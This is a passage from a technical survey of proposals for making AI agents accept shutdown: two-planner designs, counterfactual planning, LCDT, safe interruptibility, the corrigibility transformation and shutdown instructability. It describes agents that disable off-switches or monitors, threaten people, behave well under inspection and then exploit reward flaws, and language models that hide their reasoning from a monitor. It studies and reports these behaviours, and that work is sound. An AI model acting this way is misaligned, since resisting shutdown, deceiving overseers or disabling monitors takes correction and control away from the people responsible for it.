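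The reply was that the planners intervene instead of conditioning. Under an intervention, the task planner's expected value is (0 + 0 + 6)/3 = 2 and the shutdown planner's is −2, whatever the agent plans to do with the button. The commenter accepted this. However, Wentworth and Lorell suspect that bets with other agents, who think the button depends on what people want, could create a reason to influence it.

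Those bets are a problem in any case, because this agent accepts the same bad odds as a causally indifferent one. Their first idea for a fix is to add a third planner that uses the unedited causal model and whose only goal is to make money on the agent's internal bets. Its betting would pull the agent's probabilities back to sensible values. They don't know whether this planner would bring back the incentive to influence the button.

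They also expect the design to have the same problems as causal decision theory, which ranks actions by their causal effects alone. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, where a reliable predictor puts a fortune in a closed box only if it has predicted that you will leave a second, smaller prize behind. An agent that considers only causal effects takes both and usually finds the closed box empty. The shutdown agent could have similar trouble with anyone who predicts its behavior by simulating it. They suggest intervening on every simulated copy of the button as well as the real one, which assumes that the agent can identify them all.

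The choice of default is a harder problem. Doing nothing is an obvious candidate because it is fairly harmless, but it is also close to the shutdown planner's goal. If that planner can't do better than the default, it can veto everything, and the agent never does any work. One commenter suggested adding a second way of doing nothing that gives the shutdown planner a bonus of 1 in utility. This could work if the planners can agree on a lottery. Suppose building the factory has a utility of 10 for the task planner and exactly 0 for the shutdown planner. With a 90% chance of the factory and a 10% chance of the bonus option, their expected utilities are 9 and 0.1, both better than the default. The bonus doesn't help with tasks where the default itself is dangerous, such as flying a plane.

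The bet covers only one opportunity to press the button. Afterward, a task planner that has won controls the whole agent and has no reason to keep the button working. To cover a button that people can press at any time, Wentworth and Lorell add a planner for each moment at which the first press could come, plus one for the case where it never comes. Each plans as if its own case were certain. A commenter worried that the planner for an early date would veto every long-term investment, because it expects to give up resources now and never see the return. Wentworth and Lorell replied that this planner has a different utility function, so it may lose nothing by a short-term sacrifice on the task planner's part. They agreed that giving each planner such a mistaken belief about the date is a drawback.

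Much of the remaining criticism concerns the proposal's assumptions. Before anyone touches the button, one planner could gain by disabling the other or by acting on the world without the other's consent. Wentworth and Lorell list this among the problems they set aside, along with writing the two utility functions and making sure the planners and the operator mean the same thing by "pressed". They also say the agent has no particular reason to keep its operators alive. And once the button is pressed, the task planner must keep planning in a model where the button is unpressed. They answer that the intervention is part of the planning procedure rather than a belief, as in ordinary causal decision theory, but admit they haven't fully worked out how this carries over.

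### Learning in one world and planning in another

A single planner can make the same assumption without bargaining with anyone. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an agent that uses one model for learning and another for planning. The agent learns about its surroundings as accurately as it can. It uses what it has learned to build a *planning world*, a projection of the future that its designer has deliberately made wrong in some respect. It works out the best action in the planning world and performs that action in the real one.

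Holtman's stop-button agent has two modes, "go" and "stop". Pressing the button switches the agent to "stop", after which it does nothing or follows a shutdown routine that its designers prepared. The planning world contains the button but not the mode, so pressing the button there doesn't stop the agent, and the agent gains nothing by guarding it. Two automatic triggers, a time limit and a ceiling on the agent's expected utility, work the same way. Holtman treats expected utility as a measure of the agent's power, and the ceiling should catch a sudden jump in its abilities.

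This design has no R_S. The agent stops because its program switches to a different rule, not because stopping scores well. It also gains nothing from the previous section's mechanical arm, which presses the button when a coin lands badly, because in the planning world a press doesn't make a good coin toss more likely. But like the utility-indifferent agent, it has no reason to prepare for a shutdown.

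Holtman defines an agent as *indifferent* to a variable X in the planning world if replacing X's function with any other distribution leaves the agent's expected utility unchanged. This is stricter than having no instrumental control incentive. A farming robot that can't affect the weather has no such incentive on the weather, but it isn't indifferent to it, because a different climate would change its harvest. If the agent's decisions do affect X, the absence of a directed path through X to a utility also guarantees indifference, so a designer can create indifference by deleting or rerouting arrows in the planning world.

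He applies this to a terminal where people can type in a better reward function when they find a mistake in the current one, which gives them more control than a button does. Suppose an agent's present reward function counts new paperclips. The agent can make 10 paperclips, or it can use its first step to type in a function that gives a reward of 10^10000 whatever happens. If the agent plans with an accurate model, typing in the new function promises far more reward. Even a 1% chance of beating the people who guard the terminal would be enough reason to fight them. In the edited planning world, the function in force today scores all future steps, whatever anyone types later. The agent would give up 10 paperclips and gain nothing by typing, so it makes paperclips. When people do enter a new function, the agent builds its next planning world around that one.

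The agent is indifferent to the terminal's signal but not to the terminal's metal, which a paperclip maker might use as scrap. The agent that stripped the copper from its wire had the same gap in its indifference. Holtman's remedy is to put the terminal far from the factory and keep easier-to-get scrap near the factory. This needs no extra theory, but it works only if nothing makes the terminal's parts unusually valuable.

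Holtman suggests using the same blind spot to trap an agent that finds an easy way past the alarms around its own hardware, since such an agent might tamper with its sensors to increase its reward. He would place a *honeypot* button behind similar alarms and give more reward for pressing it than any tampering could produce. The penalty for tripping the honeypot's alarm is lower than the penalties elsewhere, so an agent that has learned to fool the alarms should go there first. Pressing the button shuts the agent down in the real world but not in its planning world, so the agent has no reason to disable the shutdown mechanism beforehand.

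Holtman claims to have removed the *direct* incentive to resist a stop, but he concedes that indirect ones remain because the planning world still contains people. His example is an agent that threatens to kill everybody unless they help it make paperclips. If it predicts people well, it will find that the threat works better once it has blocked the way to the stop button, presumably because people who think they can still stop the agent are less likely to give in. The agent then has a reason to control the button even though the button can't affect it in the planning world. If the overseers always reach the button first, this plan fails and the incentive disappears. If the plan looks very likely to succeed, the agent's expected utility may pass the ceiling, which shuts the agent down before it can act. Holtman says the agent has become unsafe in the cases between these two.

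A control that doesn't work can also provoke people. In simulations from Holtman's earlier work, people in the planning world physically attack the agent because their terminal doesn't work, and this affects what the agent does in the real world. Taylor's bombs, which people turn to when the button fails, raise the same difficulty. A designer who can read and edit the planning world directly could give its people powerful weapons, so that the agent doesn't expect to win a fight. Holtman warns that this could make the terminal agent more dangerous. He finds it easier to combine the terminal design with the opposite edit, removing some of people's real weapons from the planning world so that the agent doesn't plan around them.

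None of this ensures that the machines an agent builds can be stopped. If an agent's present reward counts petrol cars and it plans with that reward for ever, it will choose a machine that always makes petrol cars over one that switches to electric cars when somebody presses the button. This example appears in Wentworth and Lorell's discussion with their commenters as an objection to an older design of Holtman's, and a defender cited simulations in which that agent did not build unstoppable successors. For the 2021 stop-button agent, Holtman says that a subagent is unlikely to have the main agent's safety mechanisms, and he calls the general problem of stopping subagents unsolved. The ceiling on expected utility helps only if it is triggered before the subagent starts running.

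Holtman rejects the familiar objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent will see that the stop button limits its reward and remove it. He thinks this confuses the agent in the planning world, which has the reward function, with the agent in the real world, which only copies the planning agent's actions. That seems right for a system that works this way, but it leaves open how to build a powerful system that keeps planning with an edited model when it has an accurate one available. Holtman also lists other ways the design could fail. The learned model may be inaccurate in a place that matters for safety, or a random exploratory action may break the button. He doesn't think any design can reduce these risks to zero, and he recommends using several independent safety mechanisms.

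### Fixing what people want

Most of the odd behaviour of the people in Holtman's planning world comes from a control that they try to use and that doesn't work. The forum proposal *Stop button* moves the intervention back to whether people try to press the button at all. Let B measure whether the button goes down and the AI shuts off, and let V be whatever utility function the AI had before. The AI chooses the policy that maximises

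U = B_s + V_f,

where B_s is the value of B if a human tries to press the button, and V_f is the value of V if no human does. In form this is causal indifference with the cut at the person's attempt, before the button and the wire.

The position of the cut affects how an AI handles small accidents. *stop buttons and causal graphs* describes a design that is indifferent to the state of the button. An AI of that kind ignores a hand moving towards the button, and it won't avoid standing on a button left on the floor. Under B_s + V_f, standing on the button would shut the AI down when nobody wanted it to, which lowers V_f. Blocking the hand would lower B_s. The AI therefore has a reason to keep the button within people's reach and out of its own way.

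The AI may go too far to raise B_s. A person who wants to press the button might trip on the way, so the AI could watch people for any sign that they want to press it and then press it for them. It also has a reason to keep people alive, since dead people can't try to press the button, but how well they live depends only on V. The paper's worst case is an AI that keeps people alive in conditions worse than death. The prospect of being stopped doesn't make the AI behave better, because it plans as if its conduct had no effect on whether people want to stop it.

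Under this design, the AI acts on a wish to stop regardless of what caused it. In one of the author's scenarios, hostile aliens want the AI out of the way and alter people's minds until they want to press the button. The AI presses it for them and gets a high score on both terms. Because the design treats the wish as fixed from outside, the AI has no reason to manipulate people, but it also has no reason to care whether someone else has. It is also unclear whose wish counts. Read literally, "no human tries" requires everyone on Earth to agree that the AI should keep running, but if the definition covers only people nearby, there may be nobody there.

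The proposal clearly fails to handle subagents, as the author acknowledges. If the AI has sent out drones and people then press the button, the AI stops but the drones carry on. In the author's table of scenarios, a case where such drones go on to kill everybody scores high on both terms. The AI also has a slight reason to delegate, because an accidental press would interrupt its own work but not the drones'.

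The longest argument in the comments is about whether the AI can find out which case it is in. Suppose it has learned to expect either a world where nobody tries to press the button, whatever happens, or a world where somebody eventually tries, whatever happens. Serving both cases at once takes a lot of resources, so the AI benefits from finding out early which one is real. A critic pointed out that it could do this by frightening people. If they are terrified and still nobody tries to press the button, the AI must be in the first world and can ignore the button. It therefore has a reason to act threateningly even though it gains nothing by changing what people want.

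The author replied that the AI's model contains no link between its threats and people's wishes, so a threat would look useless as a test. The critic doubted that this would last. An AI capable of ambitious plans will have learned much about how people react, and it could notice that people who ignore a death threat are behaving strangely. Real people do react, so the AI would be in a situation that neither of its two cases describes. The author then redefined the stopping case to include every history in which someone tries to stop the AI at some point, but the critic believed that a similar argument would defeat that version too.

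The critic's point seems strong, but only for long interactions. In the basic shutdown problem, the request comes at one moment and the agent sees it before making its later decision, so a threat has nothing to reveal early. When the intervention fixes people's wishes over weeks or months, everything they do in that time is evidence about the intervention. Hiding that a whole population has stopped responding to danger is much harder than hiding a die inside a button, as Taylor could.

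A follow-up post, *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, proposes rewarding the AI for a causal connection between what people want and what happens, rather than for the outcomes it produces. This would also suit controls with more than two settings.

### Treating every other decision as fixed

Each design so far applies to a single button or terminal. In *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, Hubinger and Shimi (2021) apply the same kind of cut to every agent's decisions. They wanted to prevent deception but thought it too hard to define precisely, so they looked for a broader property that would rule it out along with some harmless behaviour.

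An agent using lonely causal decision theory (LCDT) edits its causal model before choosing. On every path from its choice to another agent's decision, it cuts the arrow that enters that decision. It then replaces the decision with a fixed probability distribution, its prior expectation of what the other agent will do. It treats its own later decisions as another agent's. The agent can still predict people, but it plans as if nothing it does will change their choices.

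In one of their test cases, an agent can't tell whether it is in training, where an overseer is watching, or in real use. If it defects in training, it earns 1 and the run ends. If it cooperates there, it moves on to real use, where defecting earns 4 and cooperating earns 0. An agent that looks ahead and defects with probability p expects p + 4p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 5/8. (Hubinger and Shimi give 1/3, which is the answer to the classic puzzle behind this example, where the payoffs are different.) This agent therefore sometimes cooperates in training so that it can defect later. The LCDT agent assumes its choice has no effect on the overseer, so the training case gives it no reason to cooperate, and defecting earns more in real use. It therefore always defects, and the overseer catches it in training.

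In the shutdown problem, the human's request is another agent's decision, so LCDT cuts the arrow into H even if the designer never mentions shutdown. This removes the manipulative chatbot's incentive to influence the request, but doesn't give it a reason to obey. An LCDT chatbot rewarded for conversation time would keep talking after a user asks it to stop, because continuing earns more reward. The designer would still need to reward stopping after a request or, as Holtman does, program the stop in directly.

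LCDT severely limits what an agent can do. Hubinger and Shimi concede that an LCDT agent can't even ask a person to open a door, because in its model the person's decision doesn't depend on being asked. If a person rates its answers, the agent expects the same rating whatever it says. An LCDT chatbot would therefore have very little basis for choosing a reply, since a chatbot's purpose is to affect what people think and do.

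A reply to the post argued that the agent also loses most planning over several steps. Suppose it is deciding whether to buy eggs today to bake a cake tomorrow. An ordinary planner sees that buying eggs will lead it to bake. The LCDT agent treats tomorrow's decision as already drawn from its prior, so it buys eggs only if it was likely to bake anyway. LCDT also gives the agent no reason to learn deliberately, because doing so is a way of changing its own later decisions. Another part of the system would have to manage the learning, and the argument that LCDT is safe doesn't extend to that part.

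Hubinger and Shimi answer that such an agent could still be useful as a simulator. To output what a particular person would say, it needs an accurate model of that person but no influence over them. The cuts apply only at the moment of decision, so they don't make the model less accurate. If a person chooses one action a quarter of the time and another three quarters of the time, an LCDT agent that earns 1 for matching the person's choice picks the second, as it should. In their tests, letting the agent see its influence through one other decision before making the cut brought back both deception and self-modification.

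LCDT depends on the causal model marking people as agents. If the model represents a person as a collection of cells or a physical mechanism, with no single part that counts as a decision, LCDT cuts no causal links and does not stop the agent from deceiving that person. A learned model might also use one variable for a whole room, including the vases, the conveyor belt and the people. Hubinger and Shimi hope that systems trained on human writing will learn the concept of an agent from it, and perhaps apply the concept too widely, as people do, which would be safer than applying it too narrowly.

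### The designs side by side

| Design | What the agent treats as fixed | Subagents | Main known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two planners with a veto | The button, unpressed for one planner and pressed for the other | The shutdown planner vetoes any that leave it worse off than the default | Needs a default that is harmless and still leaves the shutdown planner something to gain |
| Counterfactual planning | Its own continued operation, or its present reward function | The agent has no reason to make them stoppable | People in the planning world give it indirect reasons to control the button |
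| Causal stop button | Whether people try to press the button | They carry on after the agent stops | Over a long interaction, the agent can test people's reactions to learn which case it is in |
| LCDT | Every other agent's decisions, and its own later ones | The agent sees no way to affect their choices, so it has no reason to make them stoppable | It can't work through people, and the protection vanishes where its model doesn't mark them as agents |

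## Can a learning system be trained to treat a stop as outside its control?

The designs so far need a planner whose causal model or scoring rule someone can edit, and many learning systems have no such planner. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards and gradually settles on a policy that earns more of them. Such an agent can still learn to behave as if nobody would ever stop it, and whether it does can depend on a small detail of its learning rule.

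### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) starts with a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains on half of the robot's trips outside, and a person then shuts it down and carries it in, so a trip earns only 0.5 on average. Because the robot treats these interventions as part of its task, it learns to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to fetch boxes.

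Their remedy starts by treating a stop as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour. During an interruption, the agent follows an *interruption policy*, such as "stand still", instead of the policy it is learning. A function I gives the chance that the situation calls for an interruption, and θ is an upper limit on how often an interruption takes effect. At each step, the agent follows the interruption policy with probability θ × I and otherwise follows the policy it is learning. That policy is *safely interruptible* if, for any I and any interruption policy, it can still become as good as the best policy for a world with no further interruptions while θ rises towards 1.

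Two standard algorithms differ on this. Both store an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target made of the reward r just received and the value of the next state s′:

- Q-learning uses r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the value of the *best* next action.
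- Sarsa uses r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent *actually* took next.

A two-state example from Orseau and Armstrong shows why this matters. In state 1, the agent can stay for a reward of 0.9 or move to state 2 for a reward of 1. In state 2, it can keep earning 1 per step, but an interruption there forces it to take an action with reward 0. The discount factor is ½. Without interruptions, moving is worth 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, while always staying in state 1 is worth 1.8.

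Q-learning values state 2 by the best action available there, even when an interruption forces the agent to take the other one, so its estimate for moving still approaches 2 and it prefers to move. Sarsa's target includes the forced action. Once interruptions take effect at least half the time, moving is worth less than 1 + ½ × ½ + ½ = 1.75, so the Sarsa agent learns to avoid interruptions by staying in state 1, where nobody interrupts it, even though it has no concept of a button or a person.

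Sarsa needs only a small change to become safely interruptible. In the version that Orseau and Armstrong call Safe-Sarsa, the update target uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy, even when the agent is forced to take a different one. They prove that Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa are both safely interruptible if the world has finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and it keeps trying every action in every state.

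The last condition requires the agent to disregard some stops, because if interruptions in some state always took effect, the agent would never learn what its own choices there lead to. Orseau and Armstrong therefore have the agent disregard stops at a rate that shrinks over time. One schedule they prove sufficient lets it disregard a share c/log t of stops at step t, where c is at most 1. With c = 1, the agent still disregards about 7% of stops after a million steps. They leave open whether the rate could shrink faster.

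Orseau and Armstrong also argue that an agent need not resist a stop, however intelligent it is, and Holtman agrees. They prove a weaker form of safe interruptibility for an idealised agent that learns to act optimally in every deterministic, computable environment. No computer could run this agent, but the proof suggests that the incentive to resist comes from what an agent learns to maximise and not from intelligence alone.

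Like Holtman's stop-button agent, a safely interruptible agent has no reason to prepare for a stop. Orseau and Armstrong mention a robot that shuts down at 2 a.m. every night and should leave its work in good order first. They think this case may need a completely different solution. A safely interruptible agent also would not ask for a stop. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the usual requirement that an agent must not cause shutdown requests, on the grounds that encouraging one may be right when the agent's actions would lead to catastrophe.

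### What happens when someone changes an agent's actions

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) treats interruptions as one of several ways an agent's actions can be modified. The usual model in reinforcement learning, a *Markov decision process*, has states, actions, rewards and probabilities for moving between states. The paper adds a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that the agent executes action a in state s when its policy is π. This function can represent a person who overrides the agent, a filter that blocks dangerous actions or a damaged motor. Because it takes the whole policy as an input, it can also represent a supervisor who inspects the policy before letting the agent act.

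In an ordinary Markov decision process, the common learning objectives all lead to the same policy. When P_A changes the agent's actions, they come apart:

- Evolution strategies try out whole policies and keep those that earn the most. They take full account of the changes, so they can learn to avoid a supervisor or to look harmless under inspection.
- Q-learning ignores the changes. The equation it solves is Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max Q(s′, a′)], which doesn't contain P_A, so the solution is the same as if nobody interfered.
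- "Virtual Sarsa", which has the same target as Safe-Sarsa, also ignores them.
- "Empirical Sarsa", the ordinary kind, anticipates changes to its later actions but ignores any change to the present one. In some environments its equations have no solution.

Virtual Sarsa ignores interventions even though it is an *on-policy* algorithm. This contradicts an earlier explanation that on-policy algorithms adapt to interventions, while *off-policy* algorithms, which can learn about one policy while following another, ignore them.

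One of their experiments gives the agent a choice between doing a task in simulation and doing it for real. Completing the task earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward function earns 1 more in either place. Before the agent acts for real, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If it exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task, which costs the agent 3. The agent gets the opposite of its first choice 10% of the time. Each algorithm reached the same policy in all 100 training runs:

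| Algorithm | First choice | In simulation | In reality | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit, but the supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit, but the supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

(The expected rewards follow from the pay-offs and the 10% error. An honest agent that chose reality and completed the task in both places would get 1.8.)

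Evolution strategies found a policy that behaves well under test and exploits the flaw in the reward function once the supervisor has let it through. Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents with the lowest reward may be preferable because they make the flaw obvious. These agents resemble the LCDT agent, which defects in training, where the overseer can catch it.

In a second test, an agent crosses a small grid to reach a goal and may get stuck on the way unless it first disables its off-switch. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, although individual runs of Virtual Sarsa fluctuated late in training. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled it. A third test puts a bottle of whisky on the path. Drinking it earns a small reward, but from then on 90% of the agent's actions are random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, because algorithms that do not account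 for changes to their actions also do not account for damage to themselves. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided it.

A designer can sometimes get the right behaviour in both tests by choosing what the algorithm records. Suppose an agent chooses "forward" and a supervisor holds it still. If the designer records the action as "stand still", Q-learning ignores the stop and doesn't learn to avoid going forward. If the designer records the action as "forward" and the result as no movement, Q-learning treats the stop as a fact about the world and learns to avoid that spot.

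These convergence proofs cover algorithms that store a separate value for every state and action, which is impossible for a large neural network. Reinforcement learning for language models also mostly uses *policy-gradient* methods, which directly raise the probability of actions that did well. Orseau and Armstrong list such methods as an open case. Langlois and Everitt tested an early one, REINFORCE, on a toy problem where the agent tends to execute whichever actions its policy makes least likely. The three actions are worth 1, 0 and −1. Q-learning and both kinds of Sarsa always chose the action worth 1 and averaged −0.46, while evolution strategies mostly chose the action worth −1 and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE divided its choices between the actions worth 1 and 0 and averaged −0.54, so it responded to the modification without benefiting from it. Langlois and Everitt left a precise account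 of its behaviour to later work.

### The corrigibility transformation

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2026) changes the reward instead of the learning rule. Hudson's post about the same method, *defining corrigible and useful goals*, objects that safe interruptibility works more or less by fiat, because it leaves the agent's policy and the human's requests out of the agent's model of the world. An agent that understood its own situation would know about both. The transformation should work even for an agent with an accurate model.

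Hudson studies *updates*, which are changes to an agent's goal, with shutdown as one case. The agent need only accept updates that arrive through channels its designers have designated, so it may still defend itself against a stranger. The state of the world includes the agent's current goal. Let P be the probabilities of moving from state to state. For any set of states in which the agent has its present goal, P_C is a version of P in which a designated update from those states leaves the goal unchanged, while everything else changes as before. A goal is *corrigible* if, for every such set, the optimal actions under P and P_C are the same, so a guarantee that the updates would fail never changes which actions are optimal.

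This is narrower than the four requirements from Soares and colleagues, and it doesn't by itself require the agent to accept an update. A goal that gave a small bonus for refusing every update would also satisfy it, since the agent would refuse under both P and P_C. The agent's acceptance therefore has to come from how Hudson constructs the goal.

The construction starts from an ordinary goal and has four steps:

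1. Make the agent *myopic*, so that it maximises only its immediate reward. That reward is Q(s, a), the predicted long-run value of the action under the original goal. The agent then chooses the same actions as before, including any that block updates.
2. Let the agent refuse updates at no cost. Every action now comes in two versions, a₀, which refuses any update that arrives, and a₁, which accepts it.
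3. Pay the agent Q(s, a₀) for either version. This is the predicted value of the action if the agent refused all updates and went on pursuing the original goal.
4. Add a small bonus δ to the accepting version.

Some invented numbers show the effect. An agent wants to reach a target, and nine times in ten a tile on the direct route sends it a shutdown request. A detour lets it press a button that disables the tile. Here δ is 1:

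| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse | 20 | 20 |
| Go directly, accept | 2 | 21 |
| Press the button first, refuse | 17 | 17 |
| Press the button first, accept | 17 | 18 |

Under the original goal, the agent goes directly and refuses to shut down. If the designers removed its ability to refuse, it would compare 2 with 17 and press the button. After the transformation, its best choice is to go directly and accept. It gains nothing by pressing the button, because the prediction is already based on the agent being able to refuse without penalty, so the detour would only waste time. It also gains nothing by provoking a request, since it receives the bonus whether or not one arrives.

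The proof that the new goal is corrigible uses the same fact. If the agent refuses every update, P and P_C lead to the same future, so the predictions and the ranking of actions are the same under both. Hudson also proves that, until the first request, the agent achieves its original goal as well as before. This assumes that the original goal does not depend on which goal the agent has, and that the rest of the world responds to the agent's actions and not to its goal. People may well treat an agent differently once they know it accepts correction, but Hudson expects this to help the agent.

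The agent can still gain from an action that happens to block updates. For example, it would strip the copper from its shutdown wire, because with free refusal a working wire makes no difference to the prediction. Hudson asks designers to ensure that disrupting the update channels always leaves the agent worse off, but concedes that an action could still block a shutdown as a side effect.

The same problem arises with a helper that nobody can switch off. Hudson's second version of the transformation addresses this case. It lets the agent refuse updates on behalf of any system it creates, and subtracts a penalty larger than any possible gain for creating a system that isn't corrigible in the same sense. The designers must therefore know in advance which actions create such systems. Hudson offers no general definition of these actions but suggests that training a neural network on an incorrigible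 goal could serve as the definition for now.

### Why the agent must be short-sighted

The transformed agent can still carry out long plans, because the prediction covers the distant future. But the agent must maximize only the reward for its present choice. If it also maximized its later rewards, it would again have an incentive to keep running and collect them.

Hudson proves that, with a rich enough set of actions, a goal that tolerates interruptions partway through an action must reward the choice itself and not its consequences. An interruption changes an action's results, so if the reward depends on those results, the possibility of an interruption can change which action is best. The transformed goal does this by rewarding the agent after it has chosen and before it acts, so tampering with the prediction would come too late to raise the reward.

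Training may not produce such an agent. Hudson thinks it is reasonable to assume that neural networks are myopic by default, since long-term goals would need some training signal, but doesn't claim to be certain and doesn't test the assumption. The prediction comes from a *critic*, a part of the same network that learns to estimate future reward. A critic trained only for accuracy could steer the agent towards actions whose results are easy to predict, so Hudson suggests having two critics compete.

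A commenter on the post objected that learning these estimates requires training for many steps on a goal that isn't corrigible, which seems feasible only in a simulator. Hudson replied that a pretrained model would shorten this stage, and that the danger of training outside a simulator isn't specific to this method. The commenter also doubted that the method suits policy-gradient training. Hudson answered that one can sample several actions, compare the critic's estimates for them and shift the policy towards the better ones.

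### Tests in small worlds

Hudson compared the transformation with four other ways of training: ordinary reward, a small extra reward for accepting updates, a large one, and ordinary reward without the ability to refuse. In the first experiment, an agent had to pass two tiles that could each shut it down, only one of which was a designated channel. The agent was supposed to accept a shutdown from the designated tile, which sent a request 90% of the time, and disable the other tile. It earned a reward of 32 for reaching the target. The results cover 64 training runs for each method.

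In the second experiment, the agent earned a reward of 1 for each fruit it picked. Picking an unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update that replaced the agent's policy with one that picks only ripe fruit. The agent was supposed to pick fruit without regard to the supervision and accept any update. Hudson ran the experiment 32 times and varied the amount of fruit. The figures here are for the version with the least fruit.

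| Training method | Accepted shutdown (tiles) | Accepted the update (fruit) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 6.3% | 5.1% |
| Small extra reward | 6.3% | 5.1% |
| Large extra reward | 9.4% | 74.4% |
| No ability to refuse | 0% | 64.5% |
| Corrigibility transformation | 89.1% | 95.0% |

The agents that couldn't refuse behaved as the theory predicts. In the first experiment, they pressed the button that disables the designated tile in 62.5% of runs. In the second, they mostly avoided supervised fruit.

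The comparison with a large extra reward is less convincing. In the first experiment, that reward was 128, four times the reward for reaching the target, so the best policy would have been to step on the tile until a shutdown came. The agents accepted a shutdown only 9.4% of the time, so they hadn't learned to maximise their reward. All the agents had first practised on routes where they refused every shutdown, and 1,024 further episodes may not have been enough to undo this. In the second experiment, the large reward did almost as well as the transformation when fruit was plentiful (96.4% against 97.7%).

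### Language models

Hudson's third experiment used three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo, on 64 programming problems that they could solve only by cheating the tests. The prompt told them to cheat and warned that a monitor, another language model, would read their reasoning and that their code would not run if the monitor detected the plan. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so 73.4% of the time on average. With a prompt based on the transformation, the figure fell to 1.0%. The share of answers in which they tried to disguise their reasoning fell from 17.3% to 0.1%, and Kimi-K2.5 accounted for nearly all of that change.

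This is weak evidence for the method. The experiment involved no training, no predicted values and no bonus. The new prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor but not to disable it, so the drop may show only that they follow a direct instruction. The new prompt also omitted the original goal of not getting caught. A better comparison would have kept that goal and added a plain ban on disabling the monitor. Hudson suggests applying the transformation in training as a next step.

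Neither of the two earlier papers tested language models. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) tries to shift a small language model's answers towards accepting shutdown by adjusting its internal activity while it runs, so it leaves open what the model would learn from reward. A language model may also fail to stop even when it has no incentive to continue. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested web-browsing agents whose users added to, revised or withdrew a request partway through, and found that even capable agents often kept acting on outdated assumptions.

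Even if the transformation worked in training, it would cover only part of what Carey and Everitt ask for. Hudson says that it makes the agent shut down on request, but that the original goal must still give the agent reason to keep people informed enough to ask at the right time and to make sure that stopping does no harm.

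## What is shutdown instructability?

The indifference methods and their successors specify how an agent plans or learns, and we then have to work out how it will behave. Carey and Everitt also give a definition that applies directly to behaviour. They call a policy *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions. In these conditions, U₀ means U with S set to 0, and the agent follows the policy throughout.

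- *Obedience*: P(S=0 | do(H=0)) = 1. If the human asks for a stop, the system and all its subagents shut down.
- *Ensured vigilance*: P(C=0) = 1, where C is 0 if the human is vigilant and 1 if they are not. A vigilant human asks for a stop whenever, on the information they have, letting the agent proceed is worse in expectation than stopping it.
- *Caution*: E[U₀] ≥ 0. Stopping the system leaves the human with an expected utility of at least zero.

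### Why it takes all three

Suppose a shop owner has an agent that keeps the books. On half the days its work is sound, and letting it continue is worth 1 to the owner. On the other days it makes errors, and letting it continue is worth −3. Stopping it is always worth 0. The agent knows which kind of day it is, but the owner can judge only from the agent's reports.

If the agent reports its errors and stops when asked, the owner gets ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. If it sends reassuring reports every day, the owner never asks it to stop and gets ½ × 1 + ½ × (−3) = −1. This agent would have stopped at once if asked, and stopping would have done the owner no harm, so it fails only on vigilance. An agent that reports its errors but ignores the owner's request to stop also leaves the owner with −1, and it fails only on obedience.

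Caution deals with a different trick. Suppose the agent moves the books into a format that only it can read, and then does its work badly. On any day, the owner now loses 5 if the agent continues and 10 if it stops. The agent hides none of this and would obey a request to stop. But a vigilant owner doesn't make one, because stopping would be worse, and so loses 5.

| Bookkeeping agent | Obedient | Ensures vigilance | Cautious | Owner's expected utility |
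|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports errors, stops on request | Yes | Yes | Yes | ½ |
| Hides errors, would stop on request | Yes | No | Yes | −1 |
| Reports errors, ignores requests | No | Yes | Yes | −1 |
| Locks up the books, would stop on request | Yes | Yes | No | −5 |

Each of the harmful agents fails exactly one condition, so dropping any of the three would let one of them through.

### Requests that nobody makes

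The definition of obedience uses an intervention, do(H=0), so it covers every situation in which a request could arrive, including those in which this human would never make one. Carey and Everitt also define a weaker condition, *obedience on distribution*, P(S≠0, H=0) = 0, which requires only that the agent shuts down whenever the human actually requests it. A policy is *weakly* shutdown instructable if it is obedient on distribution, ensures vigilance and is cautious.

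The chatbot from the first section shows the difference. Suppose it never manipulates anyone and can tell whether a user is enjoying the conversation. It stops when an unhappy user asks, but it would ignore "stop" from a happy one because it assumes they don't mean it. In that model, users whom the chatbot hasn't manipulated ask it to stop only when the conversation is bad for them, so it never ignores a request. It is obedient on distribution, and its users do as well as they would with a fully obedient chatbot. Under do(H=0), every user says "stop", including the half who are enjoying the conversation, and the chatbot continues with that half. The probability of shutdown under the intervention is ½, so the chatbot is only weakly shutdown instructable.

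Watching this chatbot with its ordinary users would never reveal the problem, so a tester would have to send it requests that those users would not have sent. Otherwise, the first person to discover the problem might be a user who is happy with the chatbot but has to leave to catch a train.

Under some further assumptions, Carey and Everitt prove that utility indifference produces a weakly shutdown instructable policy and that causal indifference produces a fully shutdown instructable one. The difference arises because causal indifference scores what happens under do(H=0), whether or not the human would otherwise have requested shutdown.

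Obedience concerns the shutdown S, not the agent's decision D2, so a robot that decided to keep running still counts as obedient if the request causes its power to be cut.

### What counts as vigilance

In symbols, a human is vigilant if

E[U | pa] < E[U₀ | pa] implies H = 0,

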